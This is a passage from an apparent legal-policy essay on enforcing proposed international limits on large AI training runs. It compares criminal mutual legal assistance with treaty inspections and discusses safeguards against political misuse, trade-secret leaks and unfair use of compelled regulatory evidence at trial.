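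The draft obliges states to penalize restricted research, but it does not require prison sentences. For training runs, it requires a ban but does not specify a penalty. A state could therefore comply by imposing an administrative fine, and its regulator could then be unable to use mutual legal assistance treaties that cover only criminal cases. The articles on training, chips, research and inspections also do not require states to help another state's prosecutors.

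Miotti's draft also lacks a procedure for getting a provider's records from another country. States would share information about AI development, investigate credible threats, and report suspected developers of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council. Reporting a start-up to the Security Council might stop its project, but it would not produce an invoice that a French court could use.

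A short article could fill the gap in either draft. It would require states to make serious breaches a crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, to accept one another's requests for compute records, and to answer them within a fixed time. This is an inference from the existing treaties. A four-year maximum would also bring the offence within the UN cybercrime convention. The bill by Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so American negotiators could one day propose such an article. The bill's summary does not mention evidence.

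### Inspection in place of criminal requests

Inspectors could be much faster than prosecutors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The draft adapts these rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. Dual criminality would not matter, because every member would have accepted the same limits.

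The decision to inspect could be the slowest step. The draft requires consensus on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could protect a suspect by voting no. It also caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country. Routine monitoring of registered sites would not face these limits.

Inspection is the better tool for stopping a run. An inspector in the data centre can see that 4,096 chips are working and check what they are doing. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the customer is before the machines stop.

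The inspector's report might not help convict anyone, because it would go to the coalition, and states that share intelligence often forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission. Scher and colleagues cite this practice as a possible model for protecting secrets. Under such a rule, a French prosecutor might learn that the run took place but be unable to tell a court how she knows.

Existing regulators have weaker powers than the inspectors in the draft. American export officials need the company's consent to visit a site abroad, and the European Commission cannot use the AI Act to demand logs from a company that only rents out chips. If the EU let its regulators demand logs from such companies, the regulators could find and fine developers who failed to report large runs, leaving prosecutors with only the few cases that justify prison.

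### The dangers of faster access

A government could use a fast procedure for AI crimes to target its critics. Limiting the procedure to offences defined by the amount of computing could give some protection. A rule against exceeding 10^25 operations does not depend on a model's output, unlike a rule against "extremist" chatbots. A threshold that high would also exclude most individuals, who cannot afford that much computing.

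But a government can enforce a neutral law selectively, for example by refusing a licence to every developer it dislikes, so the state that receives a request still needs the right to refuse it. Propp points out that the US-UK agreement lets the United States decline British orders that raise free-speech concerns, and Britain can decline American orders where prosecutors seek the death penalty. The EU regulation has another useful limit. France cannot issue an EU order in proceedings it opened only to help another country, so a foreign government with no fast route of its own cannot use the French one.

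Inspections put trade secrets at much greater risk than a request for invoices does. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning an approved run would have to show its training code and data to the agreement's technical body. The body could also ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. The draft restricts copying and forbids inspectors to remove storage devices, but it requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives. A French company's model could therefore reach the governments of the two countries where its main competitors are based.

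Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider the risk worth taking to prevent human extinction. Someone who shares their estimate of the danger may well agree. The same risk would be hard to justify to enforce an ordinary licensing law, where a count of chip-hours and a customer's name would prove most of the case.

Using regulators' records at a trial can make the trial unfair, because a company usually has to answer its regulator's questions, while a criminal suspect may stay silent. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that prosecutors had made a trial unfair by using answers that government inspectors had compelled from a company's former chief executive. The court distinguished such answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a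 warrant.

That distinction makes a cloud provider's logs much safer evidence than a developer's compulsory report to a regulator. The provider created the logs for its own purposes, and the suspect was not forced to say anything. A developer's forced estimate of its own training run looks much more like the answers in *Saunders*, especially if the regulator already suspected a crime when it asked.

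A regulator might also use its broad powers to collect records because a prosecutor could not have met the stricter test for a warrant. The Protocol's rules on sharing, as published by the Council of Europe, suggest a remedy. A state that receives personal data may not use them for an incompatible purpose. When states investigate together and have not set their own terms for using shared evidence, one generally needs the other's consent before using it for a different crime. It does not need consent if its fundamental legal principles require disclosure to protect an accused person's rights.

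A similar rule could let AI regulators tell prosecutors that a suspicious run took place, when it happened and which provider hosted it. The prosecutor would then have to obtain the logs through a criminal order, with a judge's approval where the law requires it. That step might add ten days if the provider has an office in the EU, but could add ten months in Singapore. The regulator should therefore have the logs preserved before it passes on the tip.
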